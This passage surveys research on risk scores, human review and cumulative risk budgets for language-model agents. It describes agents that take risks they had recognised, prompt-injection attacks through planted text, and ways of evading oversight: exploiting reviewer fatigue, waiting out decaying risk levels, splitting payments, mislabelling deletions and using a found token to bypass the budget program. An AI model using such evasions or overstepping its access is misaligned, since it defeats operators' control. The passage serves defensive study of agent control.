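A risk score that is accurate on a benchmark can be far off in daily use. Suppose half the plans in a benchmark are unsafe, and the agent correctly gives one plan a 0.3 risk of being unsafe. If only one plan in a thousand is unsafe in daily use, the same evidence implies a risk of about 0.0004. An operator therefore has to recalibrate the score on the agent's real work, where harmful actions may be too rare to provide much data.

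### Knowing and acting

An agent may recognise a danger and go ahead anyway. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, using 328 risky situations from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates tools such as email and bank accounts. They first described each situation in general terms to the model being tested and asked whether the action was risky. They then showed it the full record of the run and asked again. Finally, they put it in the agent's place just before the risky action.

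The models correctly answered the general question more than 98 percent of the time, and the question about the full record 78 percent of the time on average. As agents, they acted safely in only 13 percent of cases. The first two figures overstate how well the models recognize risk, because every situation was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. The rate of safe action would probably be higher in ordinary work, because the situations came from runs in which agents had already done something risky. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

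Newer models do better but still have the problem. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded runs at a critical moment and asked 20 models for their next thought and action. The leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 percent of cases when the agent had a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27 to 40 percent when it had none and should have stopped or suggested something else. Models usually acted more safely when they recognised a risk, but one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, acted unsafely about half the time even when it had described the possible harm in its reasoning. Another benchmark, *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), has a separate category for agents that report a risk and still take it.

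Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a situation at a time. When they removed the review before an action ran, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe, although a careful agent should hold back more when nobody else can catch its mistake. When they increased the number of people or things affected, 14 of 78 previously safe responses became unsafe. Some of the unsafe responses may be defensible. In one case, the user approved the release of customers' personal data in advance and then became unavailable, and models released the data. An agent could reasonably read that approval as permission.

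Using one program to propose actions and another to check them narrows the gap between the risks a model can recognise and the risks it avoids. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model criticise each proposed action, using a general description of the situation. The share of safe runs rose from 18 to 80 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 5 to 45 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. A risk budget suits this arrangement because software outside the agent can enforce it.

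### Letting the agent quit

An agent that can't estimate a risk could stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 models and 144 ToolEmu tasks whose instructions left out something important. In one task, the user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

Some agents were told only that they could quit. Others were told they must quit if they could not rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely, unless they had a safe way to find out more. On a scale from 0 to 3, permission alone raised the average safety score by 0.17. The stricter instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. In the Bitcoin task, an agent with permission to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway, while an agent under the stricter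 instruction stopped and asked.

The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became no safer. ToolEmu's tasks are designed to invite mistakes, so the small loss of helpfulness is weak evidence of how often these agents would quit harmless tasks.

An agent's decision to quit doesn't provide a risk estimate that can be subtracted from a budget. The experiment's safety scores only rank outcomes, since a likely mild harm and an unlikely severe one both score 1. A rise of 0.40 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular drop in probability or expected loss. The decision can still reflect evidence about the hidden state, because the agent has read everything in the run so far. For example, it may continue after the server's name reads "test" and stop after it reads "live".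 But if the agent takes the instruction literally, its risk budget is zero, and it would have to quit even after a "test" reading because the server still has a 0.0058 probability of being live. In practice, the limit depends on how literally each model interprets the instruction.

### Scores that only rank actions

Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a method from Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, assigns each tool a fixed risk penalty. Tools that only read have a penalty of 0, tools that make reversible changes have 1, and tools that delete, send or pay have 4. The system then looks for the sequence of tools that completes the task with the lowest total

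$$\sum_i c_i+\lambda\sum_i \mathrm{risk}_i$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of using tool $i$, and the operator chooses $\lambda$ to set how strongly the system avoids risk. With a cost of 1 per step and the default $\lambda=2$, one deletion scores 9, the same as three reversible changes. The system also hides each risky tool until a trusted step has established a required fact, for example that the user has confirmed the recipient of an email.

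Hiding tools worked well against planted instructions. Iyer and Babu put text into emails and files that told the agent to use a dangerous tool. None of the seven language models used one under the full method, but each did in 25 percent of trials under a version without risk levels. That figure mainly reflects the test's design, because a quarter of the tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. The protection disappeared in a simulation where attackers could forge the required facts.

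The penalties are neither probabilities nor losses. Iyer and Babu explain that the exact value of 4 is unimportant as long as the order is right and the gap is large enough. The total can help choose between two ways of doing one task, but an operator could not use a day's total to work out how likely the agent was to have destroyed something.

Deleting also has a penalty of 4 on any server, whatever the agent believes about it. The operator could require the fact "this server is the test copy" before the delete tool appears. But a fact is either present or absent, so a name lookup that is right 90 percent of the time would count as much as one that is always right. In the published method, steps can add facts but not remove them, so if the name read "test" and the row count then suggested a live server, the delete tool would stay available.

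*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) scores an action by searching for a way to undo it. A person first records which tools reverse which others, under what conditions and at what loss. The program then tries to build a sequence of undo steps. A full reversal scores close to 1, a partial reversal such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence.

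Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task reward rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain. Four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks. Most lost reward on retail tasks, by as much as 0.24, possibly because the program blocked legitimate requests such as returns of delivered goods. Task reward does not measure how much harm the program prevented. The airline gains may have little to do with undo sequences, because for one model, a version that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same comparison.

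POLAR's score mixes the author's confidence in a rule with the share of value an undo step would lose, so it is not a probability either. Because the score takes the minimum across undo steps, a sequence of twenty can score as high as a single step, even though it has more chances to fail. The program also reads the current state from the environment's records and treats it as known, so the deletion would score the same whether the agent thought the probability that the server was live was 0.05 or 0.32.

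Reversibility is still useful as one part of an expected-loss calculation. Suppose permanently losing the live database would require 1,000 hours of staff work, and recovery fails one time in ten. After a "test" reading, the expected loss from deleting is $0.0058\times0.1\times1000\approx0.6$ hours. After a "live" reading, it is 32 hours. These figures change with the agent's belief, and an operator can add them to the expected losses of other actions. None of the methods above produces all the numbers needed for this calculation.

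### Learning to predict hazards

DreamGuard (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) learns from recorded runs. Its neural network keeps a compact summary of the run so far and predicts how the proposed action would change that summary. From that prediction it calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The first is for immediate hazard, such as deleting a file. The second is for a run that is drifting towards a hazard, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. The system blocks an action with a high immediate score, and pauses the agent if the combined evidence from both scores is high.

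On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs that gradually become dangerous, DreamGuard flagged 96.3 percent of unsafe runs and 3.7 percent of safe ones. These percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe ones, so the test was probably very small. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that was not used to train it, DreamGuard flagged 76.9 percent of unsafe runs but also 29.4 percent of safe ones. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, fast enough to run before every action.

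The summary lets DreamGuard score the same delete command differently depending on whether it follows a "test" or a "live" reading. Those scores will be correct only if DreamGuard learned from its training runs that server names matter. Its immediate score is closer to a probability than any other score here, because training rewards the network for matching the observed frequency of hazards. However, Lin and colleagues measured how well the scores separate safe runs from unsafe ones, and they set the thresholds to limit false alarms on safe runs. Neither step measures how often an action with a score of 0.01 does harm.

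The drift score would be misleading if an operator added it up over a run. Its training target is 1 at a hazardous step and the step before it, and decays exponentially for earlier steps. With a decay constant of two steps, the four steps ending in a single accident have targets of 0.37, 0.61, 1 and 1. Adding them would charge the budget for about three accidents.

### When asking is worth the cost

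An operator who has a usable probability that an action is forbidden can work out when the agent should ask a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assigns a loss of 50 to running a forbidden action and a loss of 1 to interrupting a person, whether the action is forbidden or safe. If an action is forbidden with probability $p$ and otherwise safe, running it unchecked has an expected loss of $50p$, so the agent should ask when $p$ is above 0.02. The table applies these losses to the database agent and assumes that the person always makes the right decision.

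| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Delete at once | 2.50 |
| Always ask | 1.00 |
| Look up the name and ask only if it reads "live" | 0.39, plus the cost of the lookup |

The lookup is worth making if it causes a loss of less than 0.61, or about three fifths of the loss from an interruption. Because the agent now counts the harm as a loss, it no longer has a reason to avoid the evidence, as it did under a bare limit. The answer depends heavily on the estimated harm. If destroying the live data caused a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, the agent should ask even after a "test" reading.

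Human reviewers also miss dangerous actions. If a reviewer catches one with probability $q$, asking is worthwhile only when $50pq$ exceeds 1. For a deletion with a risk of $p = 0.05$, the reviewer has to catch more than 40 percent of mistakes. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20 percent. This reviewer's reliability falls to 40 percent at request 55, after which the agent gains nothing by asking about such a deletion.

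In a simulation with 125 coding actions, sending 64 percent of them to this reviewer let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them raised that share to 57 percent. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. Turan stresses that these results follow from the assumed fatigue, not from measurements of people.

### Human attention over time

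Data from real reviewers suggest the same thing, though less clearly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved, and better code needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly.

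Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect. Some people keep watching after they turn off approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often.

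Operators can save reviewers' attention by removing approval requests that don't need a person. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84 percent fewer requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, after the agent began automatically approving commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can affect. This is safe only if the operator has set up the sandbox correctly. A sandbox with an open connection to the live database, for example, would not protect that database. For the remaining requests, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. The database agent's request should also include the server's unique identifier, so that the person can check more than the command.

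## How well do cumulative risk budgets work for language-model agents?

As the earlier example of twenty network writes showed, a limit on each action does not limit the total. Even a strict limit leaves this gap. After a hundred independent deletions with a risk of 0.001 each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{100}\approx0.095$$

After a thousand, it is about 63 percent.

Failures are often not independent, though. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work unattended through a series of tasks. By the same formula, which assumes independence, a safeguard that stops 95 percent of attacks on each task will more likely than not fail within fourteen tasks. In the paper's tests of an ordinary safeguard, however, attacks succeeded in 2.9 percent of runs of five tasks, 6.2 percent of runs of ten, and 6.2 percent of runs of twenty, where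 the formula would predict about 12 percent. A fixed safeguard tends to block the same attack every time it returns. By Boole's inequality, the total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks, whether or not failures are independent.

Several recent systems keep a running total of this kind for language-model agents. They differ mainly in what they charge for each action.

### A budget of risk scores

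TAS, the system in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, gives each run a budget of 20 points. Rules first sort each action into one of four risk levels. They look for words such as "fetch" or "delete" in the tool's name and arguments, and for personal data and outside addresses. Each level has a base score between 0.5 and 12 points, which the rules multiply by 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending and 2.2 for irreversible actions. A language model then gives its own score, and the system combines the two.

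Under the rules alone, a plain delete command uses $6\times2.2=13.2$ points and a lookup uses $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, so the database agent could run one deletion but not two. Deleting the test copy uses as many points as deleting the live database, and the lookup that would tell the two apart also uses points. Fifty harmless lookups would use up the whole budget. The language model's score may correct some of this because it takes the context into account.

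Before the agent acts, its model generates 200 possible outputs for the action. TAS scores each output and uses a spectral measure to average roughly the worst 5 percent. If the average fits within the remaining budget, the agent proceeds and TAS deducts the actual outcome's score from the budget. Otherwise, TAS returns to the state before the action, blocks that action and lets the agent try another. After about three failed attempts, TAS gives a fixed safe reply and ends the run.

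The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Agent Security Bench, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions either in the user's request (direct) or in material the agent reads (indirect). The "best other" columns show results for the most effective of several simpler defences, such as rewording the request or adding a warning.

| Model | Direct: no defence | Best other | TAS | Indirect: no defence | Best other | TAS |
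|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 87.75% | 71.25% | 43.50% | 45.50% | 34.50% | 13.95% |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.50% | 56.20% | 48.35% | 23.75% | 17.50% | 17.05% |
| GPT-4o | 55.50% | 52.25% | 40.35% | 62.00% | 61.75% | 45.65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.80% | 53.85% | 48.40% | 63.15% | 55.00% | 42.25% |

TAS had the lowest rate every time, with little loss of useful work. When not under attack, the agents completed an average of 63.6 percent of tasks with TAS and 61.8 percent without it. On AgentDojo, TAS reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5 to 3.9 percent, and the agent completed 63 percent of its tasks. Two rival defences stopped nearly as many attacks, but agents using them completed only 10 and 35 percent of their tasks. An agent with TAS used 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended one.

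Even so, 40 to 48 percent of direct attacks succeeded, far too many for a safety limit. Without the budget check, direct attacks on Llama3-70B succeeded 87.75 percent of the time, the same as with no defence. But the tests didn't include a version that used the same scores with a fixed limit on each action, so they don't show that keeping a running total helped. A good filter without any memory might have done as well.

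Other results are hard to interpret. With the published settings, the highest score in the tail gets only about 5 percent more weight than the lowest, so the measure is almost a plain CVaR. Yet removing the weights raised the success rate of direct attacks on Llama3-70B from 43.5 to 50.5 percent, an increase that such a small difference in weight can hardly explain. The paper also reports that TAS wrongly flags 36.7 percent of harmless cases on AgentDojo, but this is exactly the share of tasks that the agent did not complete. By the same measure, an undefended agent, which flags nothing, has a false-alarm rate of 43.3 percent. The figure therefore does not measure how many safe actions TAS blocks. The scoring model's prompt also has an optional field for the attacker's goal. No operator would know this goal in practice, so any test that filled in the field would make TAS look better than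 it is.

A budget of 20 points doesn't correspond to any probability of harm or amount of loss. The designers chose it because it balanced safety and useful work in tests with direct attacks. An operator who would accept a 1 percent chance of destroying the live database can't convert that limit into points.

### Charging for loss that survives recovery

The irreversibility budget, which Mohammadi and a co-author proposed in September 2026, can use a unit that operators understand, such as money. The charge for an action is the loss that would remain after every available means of recovery. Nobody knows that loss in advance, so the system charges a high estimate, the 95th percentile. In the main simulation, agents buy goods and recover an average of 75 percent of a purchase's value if it goes wrong. The average loss is therefore 25 percent of the value, but the system charges 52 percent.

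Before an agent acts, a program outside it works out the charge and checks three accounts, one each for the agent, its workflow and the fleet's owner. If the charge fits in all three, the program reserves it in all of them at once, so two agents cannot use the same remaining budget. The program confirms the reservation when the action takes effect, and releases it if the agent cancels or the owner recovers the loss.

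The simulated fleet has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to \$50,000. Their owner can tolerate unrecoverable losses of up to \$250,000 in a trading day. A price alert makes buying attractive to all the agents at once. With checks only on individual orders, every order was within its limit, but the fleet exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the owner's limit, while a fleet of a thousand exceeded it by a factor of 48.

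With the shared budget, losses stayed near 0.48 of the limit at every fleet size. A fully spent budget should produce this ratio, since the average loss divided by the charge is $0.25/0.52$. About half of the owner's tolerance goes unused because the program charges every purchase as if it will go badly.

The budget let through all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14 percent of those that the alert triggered. Once the budget was used up, ordinary purchases also had to wait for the next period. Letting a person approve up to 50 more purchases per period restored 93 percent of the activity after the alert and added \$75,000 of recorded exposure. A larger budget let more purchases through but was less safe. When the budget was set at twice the owner's tolerance, 33 percent of runs exceeded the limit.

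Stopping the fleet once its losses reach the limit is simpler but works less well. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were reported immediately, and at 2.2 times when they were reported 50 time steps late. By then the agents had already made irreversible purchases.

### When the charges are wrong

The shared budget limits total charges, so it limits real losses only if the charges are high enough. Mohammadi tested several ways they might be too low.

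| Condition | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges half as high as they should be | 32% |
| Recovery falls from 75 to 25 percent during the burst | 59% |
| Same fall, with charges raised a tenth of the way into the burst | 39% |
| Attackers' final transfers recorded as refundable | 77% |

Halving the charge reduces it to 26 percent of a purchase's value, barely above the average loss of 25 percent. Losses then average about 96 percent of the limit when the budget is fully used, so ordinary variation pushes many runs over the limit. Charges that are too high are safer but can halt work. When they were four times too high, the fleet could make only 5 percent, by value, of the purchases it proposed.

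The fall in recovery is an example of correlated losses. If every agent tries to cancel orders with the same supplier on the same day, each may get back much less than usual. The average loss rises to 75 percent of the purchase's value while the charge stays at 52 percent, so these purchases lose about 1.44 times the amount charged, yet the recorded total stays within the limit. Raising the charges during the burst helps only if it happens almost immediately. When the program took a fifth of the burst to react, the result was no better than if it had never reacted.

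Even when risks are correlated, the expected total loss equals the sum of the expected losses, and the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities (Boole's inequality). But both rules require risk estimates that are correct for the conditions in which the agents act, and charges based on calm periods are not correct during a burst.

Shared causes seem to be common. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84 percent took the same outside action. The runs were separate tests, not a working fleet, and they don't show how much loss each action would have caused. But they suggest that an operator of many agents should expect them to make the same mistake together.

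Deducting the 95th-percentile loss from the budget also works poorly for rare disasters. Most deletions lose nothing, unlike the purchases in the simulation, which all lose something. Once the database agent has seen that the server's name reads "test", its deletion has a 0.0058 chance of destroying live data, so the 95th-percentile loss is zero and the program deducts nothing. The agent could make a hundred such deletions on separate servers and still have its whole budget left, despite a 44 percent chance of destroying live data at least once. Mohammadi notes that the method could use other risk measures, and expected loss or CVaR would be a better choice for the database agent.

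A single total can also hide a failure in the part that matters most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested a filter that had to keep violations below 10 percent across all the fields of an agent's tool calls. The overall rate was only 2.9 percent, but the filter let through every attacked field that specified a call's target. A separate limit for those fields reduced their violations to zero. An operator who cares about money, lost data and privacy should likewise keep a budget for each, since low harm in one would otherwise allow more harm in another. Mohammadi's design allows separate budgets, though the experiments used only one total.

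### Accounts that last longer than a task

If the budget starts afresh with each task, a patient attacker gets a new allowance every time. LoopHarness, the system of Wu and colleagues, therefore keeps its records for as long as the agent runs. One of them is a risk level $\Xi$, which the system updates after each task $i$:

$$\Xi_i=\max(r_i,\ \gamma_i\,\Xi_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the strength of any new evidence of an attack. The factor $\gamma_i$ starts below 1, so old evidence counts for less over time. Once something breaks one of a fixed list of rules, for example by giving a false origin for a piece of work, the factor becomes 1 and the level never falls again.

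If the risk level fades after quiet tasks, attackers can wait for it to drop below the blocking threshold. Wu and colleagues multiplied the level by 0.7 after each quiet task and blocked sensitive tasks whenever it was at least 0.5. After evidence of strength 0.8, the level was 0.56 after one quiet task and 0.39 after two. Attackers who waited for two tasks succeeded in 97 percent of runs. When the level did not fade, none succeeded, even after waiting for four tasks.

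LoopHarness also counts irreversible actions that break the agent's authorisation rules or come with evidence of an attack, and it stops the agent when the count reaches a budget $B$. If the agent can take at most $m$ irreversible actions between checks, it can take at most $B+m-1$ such actions. LoopHarness depends on a second model to catch unauthorised actions that break no written rule. If that model catches each task containing such an action with probability at least $\delta$, the expected number of these actions is at most $m/\delta$. With $B=3$, $m=2$ and $\delta=0.5$, the expected total of both kinds is at most 8, however many tasks the agent performs.

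LoopHarness's budget is a useful limit on attacks but a weak one on honest mistakes. It doesn't count approved actions, because otherwise a long day of legitimate work would look like an agent out of control. If the database agent's permissions cover deletion without specifying the server, the agent can destroy live data without using any of the budget. A deleted draft also counts as much as a deleted database.

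Wu and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, most of which could be detected only by looking across several tasks. The attacks succeeded in 0.1 percent of runs with LoopHarness and in 88.4 to 97.6 percent with the alternatives. Agents using LoopHarness still completed 96.9 percent of the corresponding harmless tasks. Each attack broke a rule that LoopHarness was designed to enforce, so the results show that it enforces those rules well but are weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks nobody has thought of.

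Attackers can also exploit the permanent risk level. When attackers tried only to trigger it, none of the affected runs finished all its work. LoopHarness has no secure procedure for lowering the level, so a single planted violation can disable the agent for the rest of the session. Mohammadi warns of a similar attack on spending budgets, in which a hijacked agent reserves the whole allowance and leaves nothing for other agents.

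### Charging for the risk an action adds

Insurers set money aside for each risk they take on, and Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies the same idea to single actions. The charge for an action $a$ is the risk it adds compared with a safe default $a^0$:

$$c(a)=\rho(L^{a})-\rho(L^{a^0})$$

Here $L^a$ is the final loss if the agent takes the action, $L^{a^0}$ is the loss if it takes the default, and $\rho$ is a risk measure that Chen applies step by step so that it stays consistent over time. If the action is deleting a table, the default might be to record the proposed deletion without carrying it out. The contract fixes each default in advance, because an operator who could choose it later might pick one almost as dangerous as the action, and the action would then use almost none of the risk budget.

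A program estimates an upper limit on the risk an action would add. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the program deducts it and lets the action run. Otherwise it blocks the action, takes a default action instead, or asks a person. The actual risks then add up to no more than the budget, provided no estimate was too low.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) implements the method and divides the permitted chance of error among the actions, as a planner divides a risk budget among steps. If the chance that any charge is too low must stay below 5 percent over a hundred actions, and each action gets an equal share, then each charge must cover the loss with probability 0.9995. The database agent's deletion after a "test" reading has a 0.0058 chance of destroying live data, which exceeds the 0.0005 allowed, so the program has to charge the full value of that data. This prevents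 uncharged deletions, but it also stops the agent from deleting anything unless its budget would cover the whole loss.

Tests on a real database showed a similar all-or-nothing pattern. Chen recorded 360 action sequences proposed by three language models, then replayed them under different budgets. There were no losses with budgets up to 5,250, and only minor ones with slightly larger budgets. A budget of 6,500 was large enough to allow deleting a table. At that budget, the agents destroyed data in 53 percent of the sequences, with an average loss of \$947, compared with about \$1,075 with no budget.

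Chen also ran the models live on a task much like the running example, in which the agent had to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 500, no run lost any data. With 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. The deletion fit within the larger budget, so the program allowed it even though it was a mistake. The smaller budget would also have stopped the agent from deleting a table that really was unused. In these tests, the budget limited the size of the loss but did little to help the agent distinguish good deletions from bad ones.

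The right amount to deduct from the risk budget also depends on whose data the agent is handling. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), the same model can cause different losses for different customers, tasks and assets, so an insurer should price each monitored run instead of each model.

### Who should keep the account?

The agent could keep its own running total, as in the design that *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes for military agents. Each tool call has a score between 0 and 1, the agent's tool-use module adds up the scores, and the agent pauses for human approval once the total reaches its budget. In the paper's example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5 points and share a combined budget of 25. Because the agent pauses only after the total reaches the budget, a drone at 4.9 points could still take an action that scores 1.

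A risk account kept by the agent itself is only as reliable as the agent. If the database agent mistakes the live server for the test copy, it will also record too little risk for the deletion. An attacker who takes control of the agent through planted text may also gain control of its account.

Chen and Mohammadi both use a separate program to keep track of the risk budget. In Chen's version, the language model has no passwords and can only propose actions. If the program accepts a proposal, it issues a token for that one action with a fixed deduction from the budget. If the relevant data change before the agent uses the token, the token becomes invalid and the program has to recalculate the deduction. The program also has to handle repeated requests, since the models in Chen's live tests proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 further actions that would draw on the budget, on average, after a first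 refusal. Tracking the budget takes little time on one machine, about 2.6 microseconds per action in Mohammadi's test, but a fleet spread over several machines also needs them to agree on the balance before each action that draws on the budget.

A separate program can still be deceived by splitting. Under Chen's first set of rules, a \$500 refund had a charge of 675, more than the budget of 500. Ten \$50 coupons had no charge at all, because each was below the threshold for small payments. The revised rules base the charge on the total amount $E$ paid to the same customer:

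$$\Phi(E)=1.5\,\max(E-50,\ 0)$$

Each payment now uses up budget equal to the increase in $\Phi$, so ten coupons use 675 in total, the same as the refund. With this change alone, seven coupons would still go through before the budget ran out. The program therefore calculates the total for the whole set before it releases the first coupon, which requires it to detect that the coupons belong together.

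Chen proves that splitting work into parts cannot reduce the total charge as long as all the parts count towards the same account. An agent could still get around this by opening a new session or passing some of the work to another agent. Mohammadi's shared accounts cover work passed between agents that belong to the same owner. In Mohammadi's simulation, attackers tried to move \$1.5 million in small transfers. Checks on single transfers let all of it through, while the shared budget stopped them at \$459,000, however finely they divided the money. Separate accounts for each agent don't protect against splitting, because each agent that takes on part of the work starts with a fresh balance.

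Mislabelling is harder to prevent. An agent that classifies its own actions can describe a deletion as archiving. TAS bases part of its charge on the tool's name, so a misleading name can also lower the charge. Chen's program checks what the action does, and it charged the full 1,000 for an "archive" command with an option for permanent deletion. But when an agent sent a command to delete a table through a general database tool, the first version classified it as an ordinary outside request, charged 230 and let it run. The revised version reads the command before setting the charge, but it recognises only the kinds of command in the tests. Mohammadi's design charges any action it cannot identify at the highest rate that might apply, which is safer but will block some harmless work.

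Neither program can count an action against the budget if the action bypasses the program. This happened in the PocketOS deletion, which the agent ran with a token it had found. Chen's design explicitly does not cover stolen credentials. Before relying on any risk budget, an operator has to make sure that the agent cannot reach the database by another route.

A separate program should track the risk budget, but it needs evidence about the hidden state to decide how much to deduct for each action. If its only information is that the agent is trying to delete some data, it has to deduct the same amount for the test copy as for the live database. It should not rely on the agent's own estimate of the risk, because an overconfident agent would reduce its own deductions. The program could instead check the company's server register itself and base the deduction on what it finds.
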